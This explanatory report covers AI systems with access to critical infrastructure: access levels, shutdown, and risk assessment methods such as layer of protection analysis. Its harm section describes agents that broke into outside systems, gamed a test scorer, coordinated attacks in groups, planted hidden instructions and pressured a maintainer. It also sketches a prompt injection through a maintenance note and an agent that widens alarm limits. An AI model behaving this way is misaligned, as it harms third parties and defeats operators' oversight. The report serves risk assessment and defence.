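# AI systems with access to critical infrastructure: when to shut them down and how to oversee them

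## Sensitive infrastructure and the kinds of access an AI system can have

Critical infrastructure means the systems whose failure would endanger life or disrupt essential services, such as power, water, transport, payments and hospitals. The companies and public bodies that run these systems have begun to use artificial intelligence (AI) for some of the work. An AI tool searches regulatory documents at one nuclear plant in California, and AI sets the chlorine dose at waterworks in South Korea. Operators and regulators must judge whether an AI system's access is dangerous enough to justify shutting it down and, if not, how people should supervise it. Both judgements depend on what the AI system connects to and what it is allowed to do there.

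In the European Union, critical infrastructure covers physical or virtual assets and systems essential to vital societal functions. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) lists the eleven sectors named in a 2022 EU directive: energy, transport, banking, finance, health, drinking water, wastewater, digital infrastructure, public administration, space and food. Some of these sectors run almost wholly on office computing, while others depend on operational technology (OT), the hardware and software that monitor and control physical processes. The fullest official treatment of AI in OT is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote with the Australian Signals Directorate and seven other agencies. Its definition of OT includes fire control, building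 management and door-access systems as well as industrial controls. The distinction between OT and office computing matters because staff can correct a wrong entry in a billing database, but an error in OT can have physical effects they cannot reverse, such as the release of water from a plant.

### Where an AI system can sit

Engineers commonly map an industrial site with the Purdue model, which sorts equipment and networks into levels numbered upward from the physical process. CISA and its partners used these levels to list established and potential uses of AI. Some of these uses rely on predictive models, which learn patterns from past measurements and output a number or a warning. Others rely on large language models (LLMs), which produce text. An AI agent is a model connected to software that lets it take actions.

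| Purdue level | What sits there | AI uses that CISA and its partners list |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors, and the valves, pumps and other actuators that touch the physical process | The devices supply data for training models or for spotting deviations |
| 1: local controllers | Small industrial computers that regulate one process automatically | Lightweight predictive models that detect local anomalies, balance loads or maintain a known safe state |
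| 2: local supervisory | The screens and control software (often called SCADA) through which operators watch and steer a process | Models that look for early signs of equipment trouble and alert operators |
| 3: site-wide supervisory | Systems for the whole site, including the historian, a database of past readings | Models that predict maintenance needs or recommend actions to operators |
| 4 and 5: enterprise and business networks | Office computing | Agents and LLMs that improve business workflows; analysis of OT and office data together to measure operations and detect threats |

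One chlorine reading shows how the levels are connected. A sensor in the outlet pipe measures the chlorine left in the treated water. A local controller compares that value with a target and speeds up or slows down the dosing pump. An operator sees the value on a screen and can change the target. The historian database stores the value, and a manager sees it weeks later in a report. Data move up through these levels, while commands move down. An AI system that receives the reading in the office cannot control the pump unless somebody has built a path for commands to travel back down.

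Almost everything in the right-hand column of the table amounts to reading data or advising people. The agencies place LLMs mostly at levels 4 and 5, where they might work on data exported from the plant, and they list AI that regulates anything by itself only at level 1. But a program can act at a different level from the one it runs at. For example, a program on an office server can, in practice, act at level 2 if it has the password to the operators' control software.

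### A ladder of access

An AI system's access also depends on what it is permitted to do. Five levels of permission cover most cases: reading data, advising a person, acting after approval, acting alone, and administering the system.

An AI system with read-only access can receive data but cannot change anything. In an example from CISA and its partners, a maintenance model has read-only access to plant data, and engineers monitor its output for outliers. Read-only access still carries risk, because network diagrams, equipment inventories and safety information remain useful to an attacker for years.

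When an AI system advises, its output goes to an operator, who decides what to do and does it. The system still has no write access, meaning permission to change a setting, file or device. It can affect the infrastructure only through the operator, so the protection this provides depends on how well the operator checks its output. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking, can weaken that protection even when the system's permissions stay the same.

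An AI system can also act after an operator approves, an arrangement engineers call a human in the loop. In the control room this looks similar to taking advice, but instead of typing in the new chlorine target, the operator presses a button and the software writes the target itself. The AI system now has a write path to the dosing pump, guarded by an approval step that may be badly configured or that a tired operator may click through forty times a shift.

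An AI system that acts alone changes settings without waiting for human approval. People may still watch and intervene (humans "on the loop"), or they may take no routine part. Sharma and Pursiainen see the crucial distinction as between approval that is part of the decision and supervision that can only override it. They accept fully automated operation for tasks such as balancing electrical loads within milliseconds, where a person is too slow, if there are safeguards and a fallback. CISA and its partners urge caution with any AI that directly influences control, because a problem can escalate before operators notice it.

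Administering means changing the conditions under which everything else runs, by creating accounts, granting permissions, altering alarm limits, installing software or deleting logs. It usually involves credentials, the passwords, keys or tokens that let a person or program use an account or service. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber centre and agencies from four other countries, describes an invented agent that installs security patches and therefore has broad write access to company devices. An insider asks it to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it to. The agencies conclude that an agent's privileges directly determine how much risk it can introduce, and they warn of permissions that are too broad at the start and that nobody reviews after deployment.

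An agent's place on the ladder does not by itself determine how much harm it can do. An agent that administers an office log server may be able to do less harm than one that only doses chlorine. Administrative access differs from the other kinds because it can be used to remove limits elsewhere. An agent that can edit its own permission list can give itself any level of access on the ladder, whether by its own choice or at the direction of someone misusing it.

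Other scales include the six levels of autonomy for grid operation that the German power engineering society VDE ETG described in 2020, from manual control to full automation. Sharma and Pursiainen sort systems by the role people play. A ladder of permissions is easier to audit because an auditor can check it against account settings and network paths without judging how autonomous the software is.

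### Deployments on different rungs

The phrase "an AI agent with access to the grid operator's systems" can describe very different kinds of access, as two German projects show. *Vom Assistenten zum autonomen Agenten*, an article from the trade publisher Haufe, describes an agent in a grid control room. According to its makers at a Fraunhofer institute, it has read-only access in its pilots and calls up fixed analysis tools. The other project is in the planning office of a distribution company, where software reads scanned site plans, requests missing documents on its own and enters what it finds into the planning data. Specialist staff check its work. The control room is the more alarming setting, but only the planning software has write access. An error in planning records, however, does no physical harm until somebody builds or digs based on them. The danger therefore depends on which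 system the AI can access as well as the kind of access it has.

Among operators that publish details, K-water, South Korea's public water company, has gone furthest in giving AI control. Shin (2025), in the company's own slides, *K-water AI·DT Water Treatment Plant*, describes algorithms that analyse live measurements every one to five minutes and then set valve openings, dosing rates and equipment schedules across eight treatment processes. To dose coagulant, the chemical that makes dirt clump together, the system sorts the incoming water into one of ten types, predicts the dose, injects it and corrects it from the measured result. Chlorine dosing works the same way. Shin says operators previously took over thirty minutes to respond to a sudden change in water quality. The system acts alone, at 43 plants by the company's count, and the models Shin names are conventional machine learning,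 such as random forests, not LLMs. A Tokyo Metropolitan Government summary of the company's Hwaseong plant describes human involvement in the dosing rates as minimal, but lists 25 employees working shifts in teams of four, which suggests that people are on the loop.

Even within one plant, AI systems can have different levels of access. K-water's web page *AI Water Treatment Plant* describes a maintenance system that detects faults, suggests causes and raises alarms, and a video system that alerts staff to fires and falls. The energy system "suggests optimal operation plans", but K-water also lists pump control among its functions, so a regulator would have to ask whether it only advises staff or also controls the pumps itself. K-water reports savings of more than 4% on chemicals and more than 5% on electricity, based on its own figures.

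The California Independent System Operator, which runs most of that state's grid, chose the advisory level of access for an LLM pilot in 2025. According to Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan's *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*, the tool is meant to detect anomalies in requests to take equipment out of service for maintenance, and to recommend next steps based on operating procedures and similar past cases. Operators make the final decision. Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot* describes how the tool might find the three documents among hundreds that matter for a given request.

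The AI tool at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant has even narrower access. It helps workers navigate millions of pages of reports and regulations, according to The Markup's *For the first time, artificial intelligence is being used at a nuclear power plant* (2025). It reads documents and plays no part in controlling the reactor. In *Nuclear Power for AI, AI for Nuclear Power* (Communications of the ACM), a spokesperson for the US nuclear regulator said the agency had received no requests to use AI in the activities it regulates.

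Operators or their suppliers chose to publicise these cases, so they may not be typical. Regulators are only beginning to find out what AI utilities run. New York's Public Service Commission voted on 17 September 2026 to make utilities report on their AI twice a year, with the first reports due within 60 days, according to WXXI News' *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (2026). In October, Connecticut's attorney general and consumer counsel petitioned their state's regulator for a similar review. WSHU's *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies* (2026) lists the level of human oversight of each AI system among the details they want. Knowing that level would come close to identifying each system's rung, which a list of products alone would not show.

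### An invented water company

A hypothetical water company illustrates all of this; all its figures are assumptions. It supplies 400,000 people from four treatment plants, and its storage tanks hold twelve hours of average demand. Two operators on each shift watch all four plants from one control room, and a technician can reach any plant within an hour. An LLM-based AI agent runs on a server at level 3. Every five minutes it reads flows, tank levels and chlorine values, calls a forecasting model, and works out which pumps should run and how much chlorine each plant should add.

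| Plant (assumed output per day) | Agent's access to pumps | Agent's access to chlorine dosing | Independent chlorine cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (40,000 m³) | Acts alone | Acts alone | Yes |
| B (30,000 m³) | Acts alone | Acts alone | No |
| C (20,000 m³) | Acts alone | Acts after approval | Yes |
| D (10,000 m³) | Advises | Advises | Yes |

The cut-off is a safety instrumented system with its own sensor, logic and switch, which stop the dosing pump if chlorine rises above 4 milligrams per litre. The normal target is 1 milligram per litre. The cut-off counts as an independent protection layer because it works even if the agent and the other safeguards fail. It protects only against too much chlorine, not against the agent dosing too little.

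During installation, the contractor gave the agent's account administrator rights on the level 3 server, and the account still has them. The agent can therefore change alarm limits there and edit the list of settings that it may write. The approval rule for plant C is an entry in that list, so the agent could change or remove it. Plant D's old controllers accept no commands over the network, so the agent cannot control them even if it edits the list. A manager's summary that "AI helps us run the pumps and chlorine" omits these details.

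### Restriction, isolation and shutdown

If the operators begin to distrust the agent's dosing at plant B, they can restrict it, isolate it or shut it down. Restricting an AI system means narrowing what it may reach or do while it runs. For instance, the operators could let the agent only advise on chlorine at plant B while it continues to run the pumps. Isolating the agent means cutting its connections to the plants. It may keep running on its server and forecasting demand, but it can no longer affect the plants, and investigators can still examine it. Shutting it down means ending its operation, temporarily or permanently. A stop is any intervention that halts an AI system's effects, by isolation or by shutdown. "Kill switch" is the popular name for a mechanism meant to shut an AI system down quickly.

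None of these measures reverses a command that the agent has already given. If the agent lowered plant B's chlorine target to 0.2 milligrams per litre just a minute before the shutdown, the local controller will keep to that target. The operators also need a fallback, the manual or conventional control that takes over when the AI system stops. In this case, the fallback is the fixed pump rules and flow-based dosing that the local controllers used before the agent arrived. The operators also need to know the safe state, a condition in which the physical process can remain without causing harm. Halting plant B would keep badly treated water out of the pipes, but customers would continue to draw from the tanks, so the plant can safely stay halted for hours but not for days.

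All of this assumes an AI system that the company installed and can switch off, but some AI arrives inside purchased equipment. CISA and its partners note that some OT devices now come with AI built in, sometimes needing an internet connection to work, and they advise operators to secure the power to disable it by contract. AI can also reach a system without permission. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* documents an intruder's use of commercial models against a Mexican water utility. The utility can cut the connections and cancel the stolen credentials, but it cannot shut down the attacker's model, which runs on somebody else's computers under somebody else's account. Only the attacker or the firm that supplies the model can do that.

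## How an AI system with access can cause harm

An AI system connected to infrastructure can cause harm in five ways. It can make an error, be manipulated by an outsider, exceed its instructions to finish a task, interact badly with other agents or closely linked systems, or become unavailable after people have come to depend on it. These need different safeguards. For example, a fixed maximum chlorine dose limits the damage from a wrong calculation, but it does not help if the software that normally calculates the dose is unavailable.

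The public evidence is stronger for some routes to harm than for others. In 2026, the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic and a British government institute published detailed accounts of agents that exceeded their instructions, but these accounts concern websites and computer networks, not pumps or circuit breakers. The argument for the other routes relies more on reasoning from how the systems work, supported by a few incidents.

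### Error and drift

An AI system can cause harm most directly through a wrong output. If the system has write access and nothing checks the output, the local controllers carry it out. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), lists common faults of LLMs: they fabricate answers, lose track of long tasks, react to small changes in wording and misstate their own confidence. These errors misinform a reader when the model only answers questions. *The Law of Stop*, by the law professor Perez (2026), points out that once the model has tools and credentials, the same errors can empty an investment portfolio or erase a file system.

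Reid and colleagues distinguish capability (success under given conditions) from reliability (success on every repetition). Infrastructure needs reliability. The invented water company's agent makes a decision every five minutes, or about 105,000 a year. If it made one serious error in every 100,000 decisions (an assumed rate), it would look almost perfect in testing but still make about one serious error a year.

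According to Reid and colleagues, agents do best at programming because faults in a program usually show up quickly. Feedback is slower in water treatment. Customers who drink badly treated water may not fall ill until days later, and by then the agent has made hundreds more decisions based on the same mistake.

Drift is error that develops after installation, when conditions move away from those in the data the model learned from. Suppose that water leaves plant A with 1 milligram of chlorine per litre and loses 0.5 milligrams on the way to the most distant customers in mild years, but 0.9 in an unusually hot summer. Those customers then receive water with 0.5 milligrams per litre in mild years and 0.1 in the hot summer. The agent's sensor is at the plant outlet, where the reading is still 1, so every value on the operators' screen looks normal. Plant A's cut-off does not help, because it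 acts only on high chlorine.

A conventional controller with a fixed target would make the same mistake. But operators know that its target doesn't adjust to the weather, and an experienced operator might raise it in a heatwave. When the agent is in charge, operators may assume it has already allowed for the weather.

### Manipulation by an outsider

An outsider with no direct control over the equipment may be able to influence an agent that operates it. In a prompt injection, someone places instructions in a document, web page or message that the agent will read. This can work because an LLM receives its instructions and the material it works on as text, and it can mistake one for the other.

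Suppose the water company lets its agent read technicians' maintenance notes. An intruder with a stolen contractor account adds a note saying that plant B's chlorine sensor reads too low and that the dose should be halved. The agent lowers the target to 0.5 milligrams per litre, and the local controller applies the new target. The intruder only had permission to write notes, but was able to change the dose through the agent's write access. (In the Mexican case in the previous section, the intruder supplied the AI models.) False measurements can also lead an agent to cause harm, without any hidden instruction, since an agent that receives a wrong tank level will run the wrong pumps.

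In OpenAI's tests, one agent redirected another. The first agent wrote in its reasoning that running code on an outside company's servers would be unauthorised, and it paused. Another agent then posted "GO" on a shared message board with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated the post as authorisation and continued, though the sender had no authority to give it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists this readiness to adopt other agents' goals as one cause of a much larger intrusion.

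Agents can also attempt this manipulation themselves. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, found that an agent in one of its cyber tests had planted hidden instructions where other AI systems might read and follow them. The agent also sent real people messages and files to persuade them, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious code. AISI's *Incident Report* treats these as attempts, and its investigators found no resulting real-world harm. Neither episode shows how often a prompt injection succeeds against an agent that operates equipment.

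### Agents that exceed their instructions

An agent that meets an obstacle can try another way to reach its goal, which may be one its user would not have allowed. The clearest example is from June 2026, when an internal OpenAI agent was looking for public figures on medicine spending in Australia. TechRadar's *OpenAI sends staggeringly casual email to Australian government wishing it the ‘best’* gives the exact subject as government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. It then broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a data portal of the public health insurance scheme.

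Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes the case using emails that the government tabled in parliament. The agent read parts of internal program files and settings and obtained a list of files. It also created a small test file and read it back, so it had some write access. OpenAI told the agency responsible, Services Australia, that it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records, deleted data or kept a way back in. The agent ran without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models.

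The direct harm was small, but nobody noticed the breach for weeks. OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August, while reviewing its agents' past runs, and emailed Services Australia on 10 September. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer agreed at a hearing that the breach might have gone undiscovered without that email. The company has confirmed that its agents accessed data on at least five Australian federal and state government websites.

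The intrusion at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, was much larger. In July OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, 898 tasks in which a model must exploit a software flaw to retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model had escaped the test environment and taken test solutions from Hugging Face's production database. In a fuller account in August, OpenAI said that agents had run code on dozens of Hugging Face servers, gained complete control of one, and obtained limited private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform. The agents had also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it on its own systems.

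OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to measure the most they could do. It had not applied its monitoring of the models' written reasoning to these tests. OpenAI later calculated that this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

Three outside researchers, two from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating why the agents attacked Hugging Face. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) trace the attack to agents with impossible tasks. These agents were looking for a way to fool the automated scorer, and they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's figures support this. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 accounted for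 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the intrusion. Many agents already had the hidden answer but continued because they wrongly assumed that the scorer would also check how they had found it. The effort did not improve their scores.

An infrastructure operator can create the same conditions by accident. If the water company tells its agent to avoid chlorine alarms while a fault at plant B keeps triggering them, the agent cannot meet that target by dosing correctly. But it can use its leftover administrator rights to widen the alarm limits, which would stop the alarms without changing the water.

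The Hugging Face disclosure led Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six runs a model had gained unauthorised access to real systems, at three organisations in all. The models' task was to break into a fictional company's network. Anthropic had told them that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but because of a misconfiguration they could reach the internet. The standard filters and monitoring were off.

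What the three models reached, and what they did on finding signs that it was real, differed:

- Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs against the same company, extracted credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of production data. In all four its written reasoning eventually identified the system as real, and it carried on.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. It used credentials from one of them, a security company's scanner, to go further into that company's infrastructure. Its reasoning had noted that this would be a real attack if the internet was real, but then concluded that the setting was staged, partly because the systems showed the year as 2026.
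- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and compromised one company's application. It stopped once it had concluded that the target was real.

AISI's case came from a single cyber challenge that it ran 122 times with seven models. It had intentionally allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters. In ten runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. In the most serious sequence, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. AISI ended all the runs within an hour of the first alert, but it concedes that in several cases the margin of safety was narrow and depended on an alert person rather than a technical barrier.

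### Many agents and tightly coupled systems

Not all failures start with a single agent's mistake. Engineers call a system tightly coupled when a problem in one part spreads to the next before anyone can step in. Perez argues that regulators should treat failure in such systems as normal and plan for it.

Suppose the water company's agent pumps when electricity is cheap, while an agent at the electricity supplier sets hourly prices from forecast demand. The supplier's agent forecasts an hour of low demand and cuts the price. The water company's pumps start, and so does the equipment of every other customer with a similar agent. Demand jumps, the supplier's agent raises the price, and the pumps and other equipment all stop at once. Each abrupt start and stop sends a pressure wave through the water mains, until an old pipe bursts. Both agents have done what their owners wanted, and an audit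 of either one alone would find nothing wrong.

Reid and colleagues say that such failures can fall outside any single organisation's controls. They distinguish three settings: one organisation governs all the agents, several organisations deploy agents under common rules, or agents meet on the open internet with nobody in charge. The water company's agent reacts to another company's prices, which puts the water company in the second or third setting, though it may think it is in the first.

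The best evidence that agents behave differently in large groups comes from the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 joined the attack. They divided the work among themselves, and Wijk and colleagues judge that they reached milestones that similar agents working alone probably could not have. Some sacrificed their own tasks to gather information for the rest. The agents also hindered one another, and some refused to take part.

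A few days before those messages began, on 4 July, OpenAI's agents had also overloaded an internal company service that supplies software packages, causing it to fail. OpenAI described the failure as a side effect of the volume of the agents' sustained activity. A historian database or an alarm server that several agents query could fail in the same way, leaving operators unable to monitor a process that was otherwise working.

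### When the AI is unavailable

An AI system can also cause harm by stopping, if staff have come to depend on it. Once they hand over a task, the old way of doing it falls out of use, and they may be unable to go back to it when the system stops. The system may stop because of a fault, a contract dispute, a government order or the operator's own decision to shut it down.

Users can lose access to an AI system suddenly, as happened in June 2026. Anthropic had given Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers, and had released a more restricted version, Fable 5, to the public. On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to both models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. According to an Axios headline that Perez cites, the company had 90 minutes to comply. Access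 returned in stages, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July.

The customers had done nothing to cause the interruption. It shows that an operator can lose a model at short notice, but it is not evidence that any water or power supply failed as a result. The restricted programme was for cyber-defence, so its members are more likely to have lost a security tool than a means of control. When a supplier withdraws a model, all its customers also lose it at once, so a utility could not count on help from a neighbour that uses the same model.

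At the water company, the outcome would depend on whether the fallback, the old pump rules, still suits the network. If it does, customers would notice nothing. If nobody has revised the rules since the company introduced the agent, and new housing has since raised demand, water levels in the tanks would start to fall. Two operators, who may be out of practice, would then have to adjust four plants by hand. If pumping failed altogether, the tanks would be empty in twelve hours at average demand.

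### Were these only configuration failures?

Careless testing could explain most of the 2026 incidents. Anthropic takes roughly this view of its own cases, calling them "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software that connects a model to its tools, and alignment is the extent to which a model does what its makers and users intend. Much of the evidence fits this explanation. Each developer or tester had removed protections that customers normally get. After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI repeated the ExploitGym tests with the instructions and harness of its public ChatGPT product and found that the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold.

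Configuration does not fully explain the behaviour, however. Opus 4.7 continued in all four of its runs after it had evidence that its target was real, although Anthropic's newest model stopped. The behaviour also appeared in a task unrelated to hacking, when the Medicare agent was collecting statistics. AISI found that faulty instructions had made its challenge look impossible in a number of runs, but in others the agent overstepped even though it had what it needed to solve the task as intended.

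OpenAI also found signs of the behaviour before the tests began. During a training run that contributed to the unreleased model, agents increasingly probed the systems around them and sent one another unauthorised messages. Training then reinforced the probing, which may have made the model more likely to use similar techniques later. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that the outside researchers doubt better security alone would prevent this from happening again as agents become more capable.

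The sceptical reading explains why the agents tried less well than it explains how far they got. Training and the task affect whether an agent attempts something out of bounds, while configuration largely determines what it can then reach. Anthropic's newest model gives some reason to hope that training can reduce such attempts, although Anthropic cautions that three separate incidents are not a controlled comparison.

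Calling an incident a configuration failure is not very reassuring for a utility, because configuration failures are common. Anthropic and its testing partner are specialists, yet they took until July to find a mistake that first had consequences in April. The leftover administrator rights on the water company's agent are the same kind of mistake.

### How often it happens

The published counts differ enormously.

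| Source | What it counted | How many overstepped | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet | 6 runs (about 1 in 23,500) | Models told that they had no internet access; standard filters and monitoring off |
| AISI | 122 runs of one cyber challenge | 10 runs (about 1 in 12) | Internet access allowed; cyber filters off |
| Wijk and colleagues | About 1,200 agents on the message board, from tens of thousands launched | About 700 joined the attack | Reduced safeguards; many impossible tasks |

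Anthropic counted only break-ins at real organisations, whereas AISI counted any distinct action outside the limits of the test. The rates also differ between models. AISI's figures imply that Mythos 5 overstepped in nine of its 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35. None of these rates applies to a deployed agent with its safeguards on and a feasible task, which probably oversteps much less often.

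An average rate can also hide how these failures cluster. At the height of the Hugging Face attack, more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board quickly joined in. Copies of one model that read the same messages tend to go wrong together, so a company that runs one agent at each of four plants should not assume that only one will misbehave at a time.

Counts of reported incidents do not give a rate of harm either. Perez analysed 1,213 cases of AI harm, but nobody knows how many uses of AI they came from. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents, after reviewing what it describes as billions of runs. The number of organisations notified depends on what the company looked for and recognised.

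The four disclosures show that AI agents can break into computer systems and change things there. None describes an agent that interrupted a power, water or transport service; the nearest case is the outage of OpenAI's own package service. None involved an agent that already had legitimate control of a physical process, as the water company's agent does, so they do not show how often an agent in charge of pumps would endanger the supply.

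Incidents may also be missing from the record. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed the intrusion. Earlier in the year, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki site. OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters reported it (Nolan, 2026, in Fortune). The company then acknowledged in a statement that the industry has no clear standard for reporting such behaviour (Citizen Digital, *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*).

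## Estimating the risk of a particular connection

No operator can look up how often an AI agent will misuse a connection to a chlorine pump, because nobody has collected such rates. The operator has to estimate the risk of each connection from what the agent can reach and which safeguards stand in the way. The assessment takes six questions in order:

1. Which accounts, devices and services can the AI system reach, directly or through others?
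2. What is the worst credible consequence?
3. Would harm arrive before staff could notice and intervene?
4. Could anyone reverse the damage?
5. How often is a dangerous action likely to occur?
6. Which safeguards would still work if the AI system went wrong?

Likelihood comes late because a connection that cannot do serious harm needs no calculation.

### What the system can reach

The list starts with the AI system's own accounts and permissions, then adds everything they give it access to. At the water company, the agent's account has administrator rights on the level 3 server, so the list includes everything that server can write to, not only the settings the company meant the agent to change. CISA and its partners advise operators to also record the components that rely on the AI. If the maintenance team plans its work from the agent's demand forecast, the maintenance plan belongs on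 the list.

The risk of a connection also depends on stored information. According to *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), the later behaviour of an agent that runs continuously depends on its saved task lists, its credentials and the changes it has already made elsewhere. The paper also describes experiments in which agents passed work down a hierarchy. In some hierarchies, breaches of authorisation became more common as the chain grew longer, even when the agents completed more of their tasks. An assessor should therefore follow each chain of delegation to its end. If the agent can ask a scheduling agent to book a pump repair, the list of what it can reach should include whatever the scheduling agent can reach.

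A list of permissions does not show how things could go wrong. *From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk* (2026) traces failures through seven layers, from the operator's intent down through planning, tools, data and communications to the physical process. At each layer, information can be corrupted, late, missing or replayed. For example, an agent with the correct permissions but a two-hour-old chlorine reading will set the dose for water that has already left the plant.

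### The worst credible consequence

The assessor next asks what the worst command could do if every safeguard failed. British guidance for fuel depots, *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, starts the same way. It tells companies to assume that the walls around the tanks fail or overflow, work out where the liquid would go, and only then assess the worst credible scenarios.

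At plant B, the size of the dosing pump limits how much chlorine can be added. We assume that at full speed the pump raises chlorine to 20 milligrams per litre, and that this would make people ill. Plant B supplies 30% of the company's water, enough for about 120,000 people. Dosing no chlorine needs a separate assessment because the harm would be slower and the safeguards are different.

Experienced analysts can underestimate or overestimate the risk at this step. Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026), in *Key Issues after 30 Years of Implementing LOPA*, discuss the Buncefield fire in England, which began when a petrol tank overflowed. They think most analysts would have predicted only a pool of burning petrol inside the tank's containment wall. Instead, a series of explosions started a fire that engulfed 20 large tanks, burned for five days and cost about £1 billion. But they criticise analysts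 who assume that a pipe will break open every time it gets colder than its design allows, when this may happen only once in 50 or 100 cases.

### Time to harm, time to intervene

Suppose that overdosed water takes 90 minutes to pass through plant B and reach the outlet valve. An alarm sounds after 5 minutes, the operators need 10 more to work out what is wrong, and they close the valve from the control room in 1 minute. That leaves 74 minutes. If the remote control fails, a technician needs up to an hour to drive there, which leaves 15 minutes. If the operators are also busy with another plant and don't notice the alarm until 30 minutes after the overdosed water enters plant B, the technician could arrive 10 minutes too late.

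The valve matters because stopping the dosing pump would not remove the chlorine already in the water. Staff can dilute or drain the water until it passes the valve, but after that they can only warn customers. Other effects of the agent's access also differ in whether, and for how long, staff can correct them. They can fix a bad pump schedule while the tanks are still full, but they cannot take back a network diagram that the agent has sent outside the company.

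### Layer of protection analysis

For the few scenarios that are both severe and hard to reverse, process engineers often use layer of protection analysis (LOPA). Chemical companies developed it in the 1990s, and the first textbook appeared in 2001. Bridges and Dowell, its principal authors, estimate that engineers have since carried out several million of these analyses. The calculation is a multiplication:

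frequency of harm = frequency of the initiating event × probability that layer 1 fails × probability that layer 2 fails × …

The initiating event is whatever starts the trouble, here a dangerous dosing command. Each layer is a safeguard that could stop the event by itself. A layer's probability of failure on demand is the share of times it fails when needed.

*HSE Experience of Incorporating Human Reliability into LOPA and SIL Analysis* (Chambers, 2016) gives a simple approximation of how often equipment that staff test at intervals will fail when needed. The formula multiplies the rate of hidden dangerous faults by half the time between tests, because a hidden fault will, on average, have been there for half the interval. If a cut-off develops such a fault 0.02 times a year and staff test it every year, it fails on about 1 in 100 demands. If they test it only every five years, it fails on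 about 1 in 20.

The international standards IEC 61508, for electronic safety systems in general, and IEC 61511, for the process industries, sort safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs). The ranges below come from The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024) and, for the hourly rates, from the instrument maker PR electronics.

| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Risk reduction | Dangerous failures per hour |
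|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to below 0.1 | More than 10, up to 100 times | 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to below 0.01 | More than 100, up to 1,000 times | 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to below 0.001 | More than 1,000, up to 10,000 times | 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to below 0.0001 | More than 10,000, up to 100,000 times | 10⁻⁹ to below 10⁻⁸ |

The probabilities of failure on demand apply to safeguards that have to act no more than once a year, according to HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator. The hourly failure rates apply to safeguards that act more often or continuously. A level describes a complete function, from the sensor through the logic to the valve or switch.

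### Which safeguards count

LOPA gives a sensible answer only if the layers fail independently of one another and of the initiating event. Chambers, a specialist at HSE's laboratory, adds that each layer must be able to detect the problem, decide what to do and act without help, and that the company must have records to prove that it can.

These rules exclude many apparent safeguards. HSE assumes that an operator in a well-designed system fails to take the right action on 1 demand in 10, or 1 in 100 at best. The water company has two operators on a shift, but it cannot multiply 1 in 10 by 1 in 10 to get 1 in 100. Bridges and colleagues explain that analysts may count a work group only once in a scenario. Chambers reports that HSE gives the operator no credit if the warning comes from the control system's own sensor and alarm, or if the operator has other demands on their time. The company's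 two operators watch four plants, so a strict assessor might object that they have other demands on their time.

A limit programmed into a controller must meet a similar standard. Under IEC 61511, as Chambers describes it, the company can claim a risk reduction factor of less than 10 for an ordinary control system used as a protection layer. To claim 1 failure in 100 demands, it must build and test the limit as a SIL 1 safety function. The figure must also account for everything that could defeat the limit, including human error. In an example from Bridges and colleagues, pressure relief valves fail on roughly 0.1% to 2% of demands, but the chance that somebody has disabled the relief valve by leaving a neighbouring valve shut is about 1% to 4%. A technician could similarly disable the chlorine limit by bypassing it for a test and forgetting to restore it.

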